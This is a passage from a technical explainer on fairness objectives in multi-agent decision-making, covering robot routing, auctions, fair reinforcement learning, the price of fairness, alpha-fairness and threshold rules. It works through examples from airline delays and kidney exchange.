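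Total waiting time is also a sum, but over the people at the sites rather than the robots. When the first robot does everything, it reaches the sites at times 2, 4 and 6, for a total wait of 12. When the robots share the work, the times are 2, 4 and 4, for a total of 10. An operator who wants to minimise total waiting should therefore choose the same plan as one with a deadline, even though it uses more fuel.

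Standard software may not offer the right objective. *HEHA* (2025), which concerns robots exploring unknown terrain, notes that most routing algorithms minimise total energy or distance, which can make exploration take longer. *Construct, Merge, Solve & Adapt with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists last-mile delivery, robot patrols and technicians' rounds as cases where the longest route matters more than the total.

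Minimising only the longest route can leave unnecessary movement in the other robots' routes. According to *Sampling-Based Multi-Modal Multi-Robot Multi-Goal Path Planning* (2025), this can happen when plans minimise finishing time alone, and a small penalty on total path length discourages it. *Structural Induced Exploration for Balanced and Scalable Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2025) uses an adjustable weight λ, minimising λ times the total plus (1 − λ) times the longest route. In the example on the line, the one-robot plan scores 6 for any λ and the shared plan scores 4 + 4λ, so the shared plan is better when λ is below 1/2.

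### When robots get in each other's way

Yu and LaValle (2015), in *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs*, study robots that must reach their own goals without colliding. They consider four objectives: total arrival time, last arrival time, total distance and longest distance. For every pair, they find problems where no plan is best on both.

In one example, three robots on a ring must all move in the same direction, and one stretch of the ring has length x. If they go clockwise, the last robot arrives after x + 1 steps and the arrival times add up to 2x + 3. If they go anticlockwise, the last robot arrives after x + 4 steps and the total is x + 12. Going clockwise always gets the last robot there sooner, but going anticlockwise gives a smaller total when x is above 9. When x = 100, going clockwise saves three steps for the last arrival but raises the total from 112 to 203.

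Two sum objectives can also conflict with each other. Suppose four robots can all take a path of length 3, or one of them can take a different path of length 4. Sending all four down the short path minimises total distance, at 12, but they have to queue, so their arrival times add up to 18. Sending one down the longer path raises total distance to 13 but cuts total time to 16. A designer who chooses the sum objective must therefore still decide whether to add up distances or times.

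Optimising any of the four objectives is NP-hard. Even the sum is hard to optimise here, because one robot's path can block another's, so a designer can't plan for each robot separately. In a companion paper from the same year, Yu and LaValle used integer programming and heuristics to find near-optimal plans for hundreds of robots, often within seconds.

### Dividing sites by auction

Even without collisions, dividing sites among robots is NP-hard for both the total and the longest route. Robots can find approximate solutions with an auction, which requires little communication. In *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2006), the auction works like this:

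1. Each robot bids on every unassigned site. Its bid is the distance that visiting the site would add to its route.
2. The lowest bid wins that site.
3. The robots bid again, taking into account the sites they already have, until no sites are left.

On the line, the first robot wins all three sites with bids of 2, because the second robot never bids less than 4. This minimises the total distance. To shorten the longest route, each robot can instead bid the total length of its route with the site added. The first robot then wins the site at 2 with a bid of 2. Next, it bids 4 for the site at 4, and the second robot bids 4 for the site at 6. Whichever robot wins this tie, the other wins the remaining site, so both finish with routes of length 4.

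Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues (2005), in *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing*, gave the first performance guarantees for auctions with a range of team objectives. Koenig and colleagues report that when the objective is the sum, the total distance is at most twice the optimum, provided that distances are symmetric, the same for all robots and never shortened by a detour. Kishimoto and Sturtevant (2008), in *Optimized Algorithms for Multi-Agent Routing*, report a much weaker guarantee for the longest route, 2n times the optimum for n robots, or 10 times for a team of five. The method in *An Approximation Algorithm for Time Optimal Multi-Robot Routing* guarantees a finishing time within 5 times the optimum however many robots there are.

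Kishimoto and Sturtevant's experiments, with five robots and 50 sites, also suggest that the longest route is more sensitive to poor distance estimates than the total is. On their largest maps, estimates that ignored obstacles added about 8% to the total but more than a quarter to the longest route. One robot's unexpected detour can lengthen the longest route a lot, but it makes up a smaller share of the total.

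An example from Koenig and colleagues shows how much extra travel a shorter finishing time can require. Ten robots are each 100 metres from their own site, and neighbouring sites are 1 metre apart. One robot can visit all the sites by travelling 109 metres. If each robot visits its own site, the total is 1,000 metres. Koenig and colleagues use this to show how badly robots can do on the total if they bid for every site at once without considering the distances between sites. But sending each robot to its own site also makes the longest route as short as possible, because no site is less than 100 metres from any robot. Min-max therefore uses about nine times as much fuel to finish about 8% sooner.

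The objective can also affect which allocation method is best. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, compared six methods on 500 layouts in which robots had to visit ten sites and often lost each other's messages. A genetic algorithm that keeps improving plans for the whole team did best on the longest route taken by any robot, which averaged 24.5 steps. A method in which each robot also plans for some of its teammates did best on the total, averaging 66.95 steps, but the genetic algorithm was close behind at 67.22. The methods differed far more in computing time. With perfect communication, the genetic algorithm typically took 1.3 seconds to produce an allocation, while a matching method took 5 milliseconds. In the main tests, the matching method's longest route was only about 1% longer than the genetic algorithm's.

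### Sharing burdens over time

A group that makes a series of decisions can spread the burdens over time, but doing this well is harder than minimising their total. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2025), in *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores*, consider a town that chooses one event each month from a list. Each resident objects to some events, and their burden is the number of months in which the town holds an event they object to.

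A greedy rule that selects the event with the fewest objections each month minimises the total burden, because one month's choice doesn't affect the burdens that other months add. Suppose three residents always object to fireworks and two always object to a market. Over ten months, the greedy rule selects ten markets, which gives two residents a burden of 10 each, for a total of 20. The min-max rule selects five of each event, which gives all five residents a burden of 5, for a total of 25.

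Finding the min-max plan is NP-hard even if the town chooses between two events each month and no event has more than two objectors. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a largest burden less than 3/2 times the optimum. If each event has at most one objector, matching solves the problem exactly.

Rounding a linear programme works well when there are many decisions and few residents. The programme lets the town hold fractions of events. With n residents, a corner solution splits the choice in at most n months, so picking one event in each of those months adds at most n to anyone's burden. If every event has at least one objector, the result is at most 1 + n²/ℓ times the optimum for ℓ decisions. With 10 residents, this bound is 1.1 for 1,000 decisions but more than 9 for 12 decisions. Picking the event with the largest fraction also guarantees a factor no greater than the number of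 events on offer.

Such factors depend heavily on whether we count burdens or benefits. If the best plan burdens everyone in 5 months out of 100, a plan that burdens them in 50 is ten times as bad. But that plan also leaves them 50 months without a burden, which is just over half of the 95 they would have under the best plan.

The greedy rule minimises the total burden without a forecast, but min-max, which minimises the largest individual burden, requires one. Suppose the town must burden either Ann or Bob this month and chooses Ann. If every event available next month also burdens Ann, she ends up with two burdens and Bob with none. Choosing Bob first would have given them one each. Elkind and colleagues prove that without knowing future options, even a randomised rule can do worse than the optimum by a factor that grows at least as fast as log n.

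### Why the minimum breaks the Bellman equation

Decisions can also change which options are available later, as when a robot moves or a factory reassigns its tools. Researchers usually model such problems as a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the system is in some state and takes an action, which gives each agent a reward. The state and action also determine the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for slightly less.

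If there is only one reward to maximise, the best policy satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)]

Here V(s) is the best expected return from state s, r is the immediate reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. The equation leaves out everything that happened before s. This is safe for a single total, because adding the same past rewards to every option doesn't change which option is best.

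The sum objective fits this equation. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) points out that, because expectation is linear, a designer can add up the agents' rewards at each step and treat the result as one reward. Any standard algorithm then applies. The minimum doesn't fit, because past rewards affect who is worst off.

Suppose two clinics share a delivery drone. On day 1 the weather determines which clinic gets 3 parcels and which gets none, with both outcomes equally likely. On day 2 the operator can send 3 parcels to clinic A, 3 to clinic B, or only 1 to each, because visiting both takes longer.

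| Policy for day 2 | Expected parcels for A, B | Lowest expected return | Expected lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to each | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 to A | 4.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Toss a coin for the 3 | 3, 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 to the clinic that got none on day 1 | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

Judged on day 2 alone, sending 1 parcel to each clinic has the highest guaranteed minimum. Over both days, it gives each clinic an expected 2.5 parcels when 3 is possible. The best policy depends on whether the designer looks at expected or actual returns, the same distinction as for lotteries. A coin toss is enough to maximise the lowest expected return, but to maximise the expected lowest return the operator has to remember which clinic went without on day 1. The sum objective ranks the last three policies equally.

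Nash welfare has the same difficulty. In an example from *AETDICE* (2026), each of two extreme actions gives returns with a product of 9, while choosing between them at random gives expected returns with a product of 25. Under a weighted sum of the returns, this mixture never scores higher than both extreme actions. If the designer instead calculates the product for each actual outcome and then averages, the mixture scores 9, the same as either extreme, and a third action with a product of 16 is best.

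### A two-player method for policies

Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, show how to maximise the lowest expected return using algorithms built for a single reward. To avoid waste, they maximise the minimum plus a very small multiple, ε, of the average return.

Their simplest method is a linear programme whose variables are the discounted frequencies with which the system visits each state and takes each action there. Each agent's expected return is linear in these frequencies, so the extra variable used earlier can represent the minimum here too. Dividing an action's frequency in a state by the total for that state gives the probability of taking that action there. But the programme needs a constraint for every state, which makes it too slow for large problems.

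Their faster method uses the max-min game from the section on divisible resources, except that the designer now chooses a policy while the opponent chooses the agents' weights:

1. Start with one agent and a policy that maximises that agent's return.
2. Solve the game for the policies and agents on the list so far. This gives a probability for each policy and a weight for each agent.
3. Find the best policy for those weights among all possible policies. This is an ordinary problem with one reward, the weighted sum of the agents' rewards, so the Bellman equation applies again. Add the policy to the list if it beats the current value of the game.
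4. Find the agent with the lowest expected return under the current mix of policies. Add that agent if its return is below the current value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there is nothing to add.

In the clinic example with ε set to 0, the method might start with clinic A and the policy of sending A all 3 parcels on day 2. This policy gives returns of (4.5, 1.5), so step 4 adds clinic B, which then gets all the weight. The best policy for B gives (1.5, 4.5), and step 3 adds that policy. Solving the game again gives each policy a probability of 1/2 and each clinic a weight of 1/2, for a value of 3. Sending 1 parcel to each clinic gives a value of only 2.5 at these weights, so the method stops.

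The operator can carry out the mix by drawing one policy at random at the start and following it throughout, or by combining the policies' visit frequencies into a single policy that randomises at each step. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state can give a different result, because some policies visit a state more often than others.

Randomising also requires coordination if the agents act separately. Suppose two robots must use different doors, and under a fair policy one coin toss decides which gets the nearer door. If each robot tosses its own coin, they choose the same door half the time. Zhang and Shah note that splitting a joint policy into a separate policy for each agent can lower its value, but only if the joint policy is randomised.

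They tested the method on a simulated factory where four work cells pass a product down a line and can lend each other resources. Each cell's reward is the number of part-finished products it processes. The table shows the expected returns with 20 units of resource to share.

| Policy | Cells 1, 2, 3, 4 | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lending | 180, 198, 216, 235 | 830 | 180 |
| Sum | 117, 184, 291, 444 | 1,036 | 117 |
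| Max-min | 251, 251, 251, 251 | 1,002 | 251 |

Maximising the minimum return instead of the sum more than doubles the lowest return and reduces the total by about 3%. Maximising the sum leaves cell 1 worse off than it would be without any lending, so a self-interested cell would refuse to take part. The case for max-min is especially strong here because the slowest cell largely determines the factory's output, and the sum includes part-finished products that may pile up.

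The linear programme took 22 minutes to find the max-min policy. The game method, using an approximate algorithm for step 3, took 35 seconds and reached a minimum of 240 instead of 251. On a larger problem, with six cells and about 50 million combinations of state and action, the game method took 43 minutes. Zhang and Shah gave no result for the linear programme at that size.

### Learning fair policies from experience

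Zhang and Shah's method requires a model of how actions change the state. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, agents instead improve their policies by trial and error, so the choice of objective is part of the training.

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) studies selfish agents who take turns to lead. In one example, two players want to go out together, but one prefers the cinema and the other the ballet. Whoever leads gets 2 and the other gets 1. Over ten rounds, the total return is 30 whoever leads, but the players get 20 and 10 if the same one always leads, and 15 each if they alternate.

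Alternating leaders isn't always enough, because in games where leaders can choose to be fair or selfish, the last leader has no reason to be fair if the game has a known end. Cooperation can then unravel from the last round back to the first. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore add a mediator, a separate learning program that only chooses who leads. The mediator keeps a running total of each agent's rewards as part of the state. This provides the memory that the clinic example needed and lets the mediator reward fair leaders by choosing them again. In tests across several environments, the agents' returns were fairer than under the baselines, as measured by the lowest return.

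Running totals make the learning problem much larger. If there are five agents and each agent's total can take 100 values, every original state becomes 10 billion states. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi also developed a version that uses neural networks, which can generalise between similar states instead of learning about each one separately.

Xu and colleagues instead give more weight to agents with low returns. They use alpha-fairness, which moves from the sum towards max-min as its parameter, α, increases. Each agent's weight is 1/(ν + V)^α, where V is its expected return and ν is a small positive constant. They tested this in two social dilemma games. In CleanUp, agents must spend time cleaning a river so that apples will grow for everyone, and in CommonHarvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. Agents trained with the fair objective achieved fairer outcomes and a higher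 total than agents trained with versions of the same algorithms that maximised the total.

The higher total is surprising, because no policy can achieve a higher sum than the one that maximises it. The baselines probably settled on poor solutions, perhaps with a few agents harvesting while others did the unrewarded work, and the fair weights probably helped the learners avoid these. The result is good evidence that fair weights can help training, but fairness might still lower the total if both objectives were solved exactly.

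Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, question whether outcomes are the right thing to measure. In their setting, a group repeatedly chooses one of several options with unknown rewards, and each choice affects everyone. Suppose two agents get 1 from option X and nothing from Y, and a third gets 1 from Y and nothing from X. The sum objective always selects X, which gives expected utilities of (1, 1, 0). Max-min selects each option half the time, which gives each agent 1/2. Caiata and colleagues would let each agent control a third of the choices, which gives (2/3, 2/3, 1/3). They argue that max-min gives the two agents who agree less than their full say. In their experiments, equal influence reduced total utility and equality only slightly, though in this example it lowers the minimum from 1/2 under max-min to 1/3.

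Most of this research involves small groups of agents. In *The Optimization Trilemma*, Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026) describe several earlier methods for fair multi-agent learning as limited to very few agents. Their own method can handle thousands, but it evens out discomfort across agents instead of minimising the discomfort of the worst-off agent.

### Signs that training is failing

If training always puts all the weight on whoever is currently worst off, the weights can oscillate. In the clinic example, a learner that focuses on clinic B moves to returns of (1.5, 4.5). Clinic A is now worst off, so the learner switches to (4.5, 1.5), and then back again. The minimum stays at 1.5, although mixing the two policies equally would give each clinic an average of 3. The usual sign of oscillation is that the worst-off agent keeps changing while the minimum doesn't rise. It can help to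 change the weights more slowly, or to keep earlier policies and mix them, as Zhang and Shah do.

Smoother weights don't always solve the problem. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with PPO, a popular learning algorithm that clips its updates to keep each new policy close to the last. Combining the objectives with a smooth version of the maximum, or with weights inspired by Nash bargaining, made training unstable and worsened performance, because the changing weights conflicted with the assumptions behind the clipping. Xu and colleagues built their weights into an algorithm that limits each update in a different way, and proved that updates in its exact form never lower the fair objective.

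Agents that are well above the minimum may also stop doing useful work, since nothing they do for themselves improves the objective. The total return then falls while the minimum stays the same. Adding a small multiple of the average return to the objective, as Zhang and Shah do, rewards these agents for continuing to work. But an agent's idleness may help the worst-off agent, for instance by leaving a shared corridor clear, and the designer should check for this before treating it as a fault. One way to check is to retrain the idle agent on its own reward, keeping the others' policies fixed, and see whether the minimum falls.

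A strong emphasis on the worst-off agent also leaves the others with little to learn from. With Xu and colleagues' weights and a negligible ν, an agent with a return of 10 has a hundredth of the weight of an agent with a return of 1 when α is 2, and a ten-billionth when α is 10. Updates may also have to be smaller, because the penalty in Xu and colleagues' guarantee includes a term that grows as ν^(−1−α). With ν = 0.1, raising α by 1 makes that factor ten times larger. A designer can detect this problem by recording how much each agent's rewards contribute to an update. If one agent accounts for nearly all of it and the others have stopped improving, the designer can start training with the sum as the objective and increase α gradually, as Bothra and colleagues did for network traffic.

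## Measuring the cost and choosing a compromise

In the machine example, maximising the sum produces a total utility of 6, and maximising the minimum produces 2. Switching from the first objective to the second costs two-thirds of the total. Researchers call this fraction the *price of fairness*:

price of fairness = (largest possible total − total under the fairer rule) ÷ largest possible total

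The price is 0 if the fairer rule also maximises the sum, and close to 1 if it achieves almost none of the maximum sum. It depends on where zero utility is set. If every agent's utility rose by 10 units, the two allocations' totals would still differ by 4 units, but they would be 36 and 32, and the price would fall from 67% to 11%. A designer who quotes a price should therefore say what a utility of zero means.

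### How large the loss can be

Bertsimas and colleagues bounded the price for n agents, assuming that the set of achievable utilities is convex and compact, and that each agent could get the same maximum utility if the others were ignored. The price of max-min, with ties broken by leximin, is then at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)². The price of maximising Nash welfare, which engineers call *proportional fairness*, is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

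| Number of agents | Highest price of max-min | Limit on the price of Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 25% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81% |

The max-min bound follows from the opponent's weights in the max-min game. Scale the utilities so that every agent's maximum is 1, and let t be the best achievable minimum. The weights add up to 1, and no allocation has a weighted sum of utilities above t. For each agent, some allocation gives that agent a utility of 1, so no single weight can exceed t. In any allocation, the weighted sum of the agents' shortfalls from 1 is at least 1 − t. Since no weight exceeds t, the unweighted sum of the shortfalls is at least (1 − t)/t. The total utility is therefore at most n + 1 − 1/t, while max-min provides at least nt. The ratio of nt to n + 1 − 1/t is lowest when t = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

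Ordinary problems can reach these limits. The earlier network with three flows and two links has a total of 1½ under max-min and 2 under the sum, a loss of 25%, which matches the limit in the table. For Nash welfare, the limit can be reached whenever √n is a whole number. For example, with n = 100, suppose ten links in a row each carry one short flow, and 90 long flows use all ten links. The sum objective gives each short flow a rate of 1, for a total of 10. Nash welfare gives each short flow 1/10 and each long flow 1/100, for a total of 1.9 and a loss of 81%.

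Max-min loses 67% of the total in the machine example, far above the 25% limit for three agents, because the agents' maximum utilities are unequal (6, 3 and 1). If each maximum is scaled to 1, every split of the full hour has the same total, so max-min loses nothing. Bertsimas and colleagues also give a bound for unequal maximums, which is 58% here. The example exceeds that bound too, because their version of max-min normalises the utilities before comparing them. Their version selects equal time, which loses 44%. Without normalisation, the loss with three agents can be arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, if agent 3 gained only 0.1 units per hour, max-min would lose 95% of the total.

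The loss from max-min also depends on whether the set of achievable utilities is convex. Suppose two agents can have utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.01, 0.01). Max-min selects the last option and loses 98% of the maximum total. If the designer judges lotteries by expected utilities, a coin toss between the first two options gives each agent an expected utility of 1/2, and the loss falls to 0.

### What the sum costs the worst-off

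The loss can also be measured for the worst-off agent. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) defines the *price of efficiency* as the share of the best achievable minimum that a rule gives up. In the machine example, the sum objective gives up all of it, since agents 2 and 3 get nothing. Equal time leaves the worst-off agent with 50% less than the best achievable minimum and the group with 44% less than the best achievable total.

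Neither percentage is enough by itself. A rule can halve the minimum by cutting it from 2 units to 1 or from 200 to 100, and the two cases may call for different compromises. A designer should report the actual totals and minimums alongside the percentages.

### Measured losses

When bad weather reduces the capacity of American airspace, the Federal Aviation Administration has to decide which flights to delay. Its usual rule prioritises flights in the order of the original schedule. Researchers had proposed schedules that would cut total delay by nearly 10%, but the agency had adopted none of them by 2012. Bertsimas and colleagues think one of the main reasons is that the proposals ignored how the airlines would share the gains.

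The simulation covered two days of severe weather, with four airlines and about 4,000 flights. An airline's utility was the delay it saved compared with the usual rule, counting each minute of delay in the air as a minute and a half on the ground. The table shows the minutes saved on one of the days, 13 May 2005.

| Airline | Sum | Nash welfare | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 892.5 | 967.5 |
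| 2 | 990 | 922.5 | 967.5 |
| 3 | 990 | 922.5 | 967.5 |
| 4 | 2,250 | 1,215 | 967.5 |
| Total | 4,230 | 3,952.5 | 3,870 |

Max-min lost 8.5% of the total saving on this day and 5.6% on the other. With four agents whose maximums are equal, the loss can be at most 36%. Maximising the sum gave one airline no saving on the first day and two airlines no saving on the second. Those airlines would have been no worse off, but would have had little reason to support the change.

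The loss from max-min was much larger when Bertsimas and colleagues multiplied each flight's delay by its number of passengers, at about 31% on the first day and 27% on the second. Two of the airlines carried 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, so the sum objective gave them all of the savings. The schedules, the weather and the fairness rule were the same in both versions, so the difference came entirely from the definition of utility.

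The price of fairness was low in other applications from earlier sections, at 0.27% and 7.7% on two computer networks and about 3% in the simulated factory. It is less predictable in kidney exchange, where patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with each other. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm point out in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* that exchanges usually maximise something close to the total, which disadvantages *highly sensitised* patients, whose immune systems would reject most kidneys. The fairer rules give priority to these patients as a group, so they resemble max-min but are not identical to it.

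In theory, this priority causes little loss. McElfresh and Dickerson (2017) report in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* that the loss is at most 2/33 (about 6%) in a standard model where compatible pairs are plentiful. They proved that donors who come without a patient never raise this limit, and that the loss disappears when there is more than one such donor for every eight patient–donor pairs.

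Real exchanges have fewer possible matches, so the loss can be severe. Suppose an unpaired donor could either start a chain of 20 transplants, in which each patient's donor gives to the next patient, or give to a highly sensitised patient whose own donor matches nobody. Under strict priority, the sensitised patient gets the kidney, and the exchange performs one transplant instead of 20, a loss of 95%.

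Failed matches can further increase the loss of transplants from prioritising highly sensitised patients, because reaching them often requires a three-way swap instead of a two-way one. If each planned transplant has a 50% chance of proving feasible and a swap needs all of them, a two-way swap produces 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 transplants on average and a three-way swap produces 3 × 1/8 = 0.375. In tests on 314 real exchanges from 2010 to 2016, McElfresh and Dickerson found that the worst-case loss rose steadily as the chance of success fell. These worst-case results don't show how much a typical exchange would lose.

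Different fairness goals also reduce the total by different amounts. *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation* (Zhang, Dai and Li, 2025) requires equally sensitised patients to have similar chances of a match, whatever their sex or race. Balancing men and women overall could harm highly sensitised men, because more women are highly sensitised. In simulations, the paper's narrower requirement reduced the total relatively little.

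### Alpha-fairness and power means

A compromise rule gives up part of the total to raise the lowest utilities. The best-known family is *alpha-fairness*, which has one parameter, α, and maximises

- Σ uᵢ^(1−α)/(1 − α) if α is 0 or more but not equal to 1
- Σ log uᵢ if α = 1.

Setting α to 0 gives the sum, setting it to 1 gives Nash welfare, and larger values approach max-min. Chen and Hooker explain α as a rate of exchange. If one agent has k times the utility of another, the rule allows the better-off agent to lose up to k^α units for each unit the other gains, as long as the changes are small. With k = 2, the maximum loss is 1 unit when α = 0, 2 units when α = 1 and 4 units when α = 2.

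In the machine example, agent i's utility is rᵢxᵢ, where rᵢ is its rate (6, 3 or 1) and xᵢ is its share of the hour. A little extra time for agent i raises the objective by rᵢ × (rᵢxᵢ)^(−α) per unit of time. At the optimum this gain is the same for every agent, so each share is proportional to rᵢ^((1−α)/α). When α = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the shares are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. When α = 1, the exponent is 0 and the shares are equal. When α is above 1, the exponent is negative, so the least productive agent gets the most time.

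| α | Minutes for agents 1, 2, 3 | Utilities | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 60, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 36, 18, 6 | 3.6, 0.9, 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 (Nash welfare) | 20, 20, 20 | 2, 1, 0.33 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 12.3, 17.4, 30.2 | 1.23, 0.87, 0.50 | 2.6 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 8.7, 15.1, 36.3 | 0.87, 0.75, 0.60 | 2.2 | 0.60 |
| ∞ (max-min) | 6.7, 13.3, 40 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 |

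*Power means* rank outcomes the same way but are easier to interpret because they are in the same unit as the utilities. The power mean of order p is ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p)/n)^(1/p), with p = 1 − α. It is the average when p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p falls towards −∞. For equal time in the example, the geometric mean is 0.87, so under Nash welfare, utilities of (2, 1, 1/3) are as good as a utility of 0.87 for everyone.

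With divisible resources and diminishing or constant returns, standard software can maximise any of these objectives. With indivisible items and additive utilities, the sum is easy to maximise, but maximising Nash welfare is NP-hard. Nguyen and Elbassioni (2026), in *Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting*, proved that for any fixed p below 1, other than 0 and −∞, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even with only two types of item. For any fixed number of item types, they also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that gets as close to the optimum as the designer likes.

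Chen and Hooker object that, when α is 1 or more, an equal outcome can score no better than an extremely unequal one. When α = 1 (Nash welfare), (10, 10), (1, 100) and (0.1, 1,000) all tie. When α = 2, (10, 10) ties with an outcome that gives one agent 1,000 and the other about 5.03. An α below 1 limits the richer agent's utility in any tie, but this isn't a good reason to prefer low values, because the poorer agent can end up worse off. When α = 0.5, (10, 10) ties with (0, 40), which leaves the poorer agent with nothing. In any tie with (10, 10) at α = 2, the poorer agent keeps more than half of its 10 units, however rich the other becomes.

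### Weights that depend on rank

Another family sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives them decreasing weights. Economists call the weighted sum a *generalised Gini* objective, after the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. Equal weights give the sum, and putting all the weight on the lowest utility gives max-min. Chen and Hooker credit Eisenhandler and Tzur with another rule of this kind, which multiplies the total utility by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. With three agents, its weights are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 1.

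In the machine example, these weights select utilities of (2, 2, 0), which score 5 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Giving agent 1 the whole hour scores 6, as does the max-min allocation. Steeper weights of 9 : 3 : 1 select the max-min allocation. With constant returns, the rule jumps between a few extreme allocations as the weights change, whereas the alpha-fair allocation changes smoothly with alpha.

A practical advantage of rank weights over alpha-fairness is that they don't require a meaningful zero. The designer needs only comparable levels and a common unit, because adding the same amount to everyone's utility never changes the ranking of options. The disadvantage is that agents whom a decision doesn't affect can determine the result. Suppose the designer must choose between (1, 5) and (2, 3) for two agents, and a third agent's utility is the same either way. With weights of 5 : 3 : 1, the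 second option wins by 9 to 8 if the third agent has 0, but the first wins by 30 to 29 if the third agent has 10.

### Floors and thresholds

A simpler compromise is to maximise the sum while keeping every utility at or above a floor. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose a rule like this for income. With a floor of 0.5 in the machine example, agent 2 needs 10 minutes and agent 3 needs 30. Agent 1 gets the other 20, so the utilities are (2, 0.5, 0.5) and the total is 3. No rule with the same minimum can have a higher total. Alpha-fairness with α = 2 has almost the same minimum but a total of only 2.6, because it also gives extra time to agent 2.

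The solver's dual values measure how much the total falls as each agent's floor rises. Raising agent 3's floor slightly reduces the total by 5 times the increase, while raising agent 2's reduces it by an amount equal to the increase. If the floor is meant to protect a basic need, these values can show that one agent accounts for most of the reduction. No floor above 2/3 is feasible here, so it helps to solve the max-min problem first to find the highest feasible floor. Once every agent reaches the floor, the rule maximises the total without regard to fairness.

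*Threshold rules* switch between the two objectives. One version, which Chen and Hooker describe, comes from Hooker and H. Paul Williams. It maximises

(n − 1)Δ + Σ max{uᵢ − Δ, lowest utility},

where Δ is a gap that the designer chooses. Anyone within Δ of the worst-off agent counts as if they had the lowest utility, so the rule concentrates on raising the minimum. Utilities further up count in full, apart from the constant Δ. With two agents and Δ = 3, the outcomes (4, 5), (2, 8) and (3, 12) score 11, 10 and 15. The rule prefers (4, 5) to (2, 8) although its total is lower, but it accepts a lower minimum for the large gain in (3, 12).

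This rule suits decisions such as allocating health care, where a designer may want to help the worst-off until everyone else loses too much. Its main weakness is that it ignores differences among agents within Δ of the minimum. With Δ = 3 it ranks (0, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 3) equally, so it needs a tie-breaker. With three or more agents it can also penalise a transfer that narrows a gap. For example, it ranks (0, 2, 5) above (0, 3, 4). In the machine example it gives agent 1 the whole hour if Δ is below 4 and selects the max-min allocation if Δ is above 4, with no compromise between the two.

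The opposite kind of threshold starts with the sum and switches to max-min when inequality becomes too great, so each agent's utility counts only up to Δ above the lowest. With Δ = 1, the machine example has utilities of (1⅓, 1⅓, ⅓), because the rule stops helping agents 1 and 2 once they are 1 unit ahead of agent 3. Chen and Hooker note that this version needs only a linear programme, while the first version generally needs whole-number variables.

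McElfresh and Dickerson adapted the first kind of threshold to kidney exchange so that policymakers could limit how many transplants are given up to favour highly sensitised patients. Let H be the number of transplants for these patients and L the number for everyone else. If H and L are within Δ of each other, a plan scores 2H. If L is larger by more than Δ, it scores H + L − Δ, and if H is larger by more than Δ, it scores H + L + Δ. Suppose Δ is 10 and the largest possible total is 100 transplants, with H = 30 and L = 70. That plan scores 90. A plan with H = 46 and L = 36 scores 92, so it is chosen even though it provides 18 fewer transplants. The loss can never exceed 2Δ, which is 20 transplants in this example.

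In tests on real exchanges, the rule stayed within this 20% limit. But when planned transplants often failed, it gave highly sensitised patients nothing in the worst case. An alternative rule always gave them at least a tenth of their best possible result, but its worst-case loss kept rising. A designer can guarantee a limit on the loss or a minimum level of protection, but in some exchanges no plan satisfies both.

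### Choosing the parameter

Plotting the total against the minimum is a good way to start. In the machine example, the highest total for a minimum of m is 6 − 6m, a straight line from (0, 6) to (2/3, 2). Every increase of 0.1 in the minimum lowers the total by 0.6, so the plot has no obvious stopping point. On the first day of flight delays, the trade-off changed along the plot. Going from the sum to α = 0.5 reduced the total saving by 210 minutes and raised the worst-off airline's saving by 802.5. Going on to max-min reduced the total by another 150 minutes but raised the minimum by only 165. When the plot bends like this, a rule near the bend achieves most of the possible gain in the minimum with a modest loss in the total.

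The designer can also ask the people responsible for the decision how large a loss they would accept for one agent so that another, with half its utility, gains 1 unit. An answer of 4 implies that α = 2, since 2² = 4. Repeating the question with a different gap helps. With α = 2, an agent who is ten times better off could lose 100 units for each unit the other gains. Someone who finds that excessive either wants a lower α or has views that no single α can represent, in which case a floor may fit better.

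Bertsimas and colleagues suggest choosing α from worst-case limits that depend only on the number of agents. They argue that a permanent policy shouldn't depend on past data, because the airlines would disagree about which days to use. With four agents and equal maximum utilities, α = 2 roughly balances the worst-case losses in the total and the minimum, at about 30% each. It worked well on the first day of flight delays, losing 7.6% of the total and 3.9% of the minimum.

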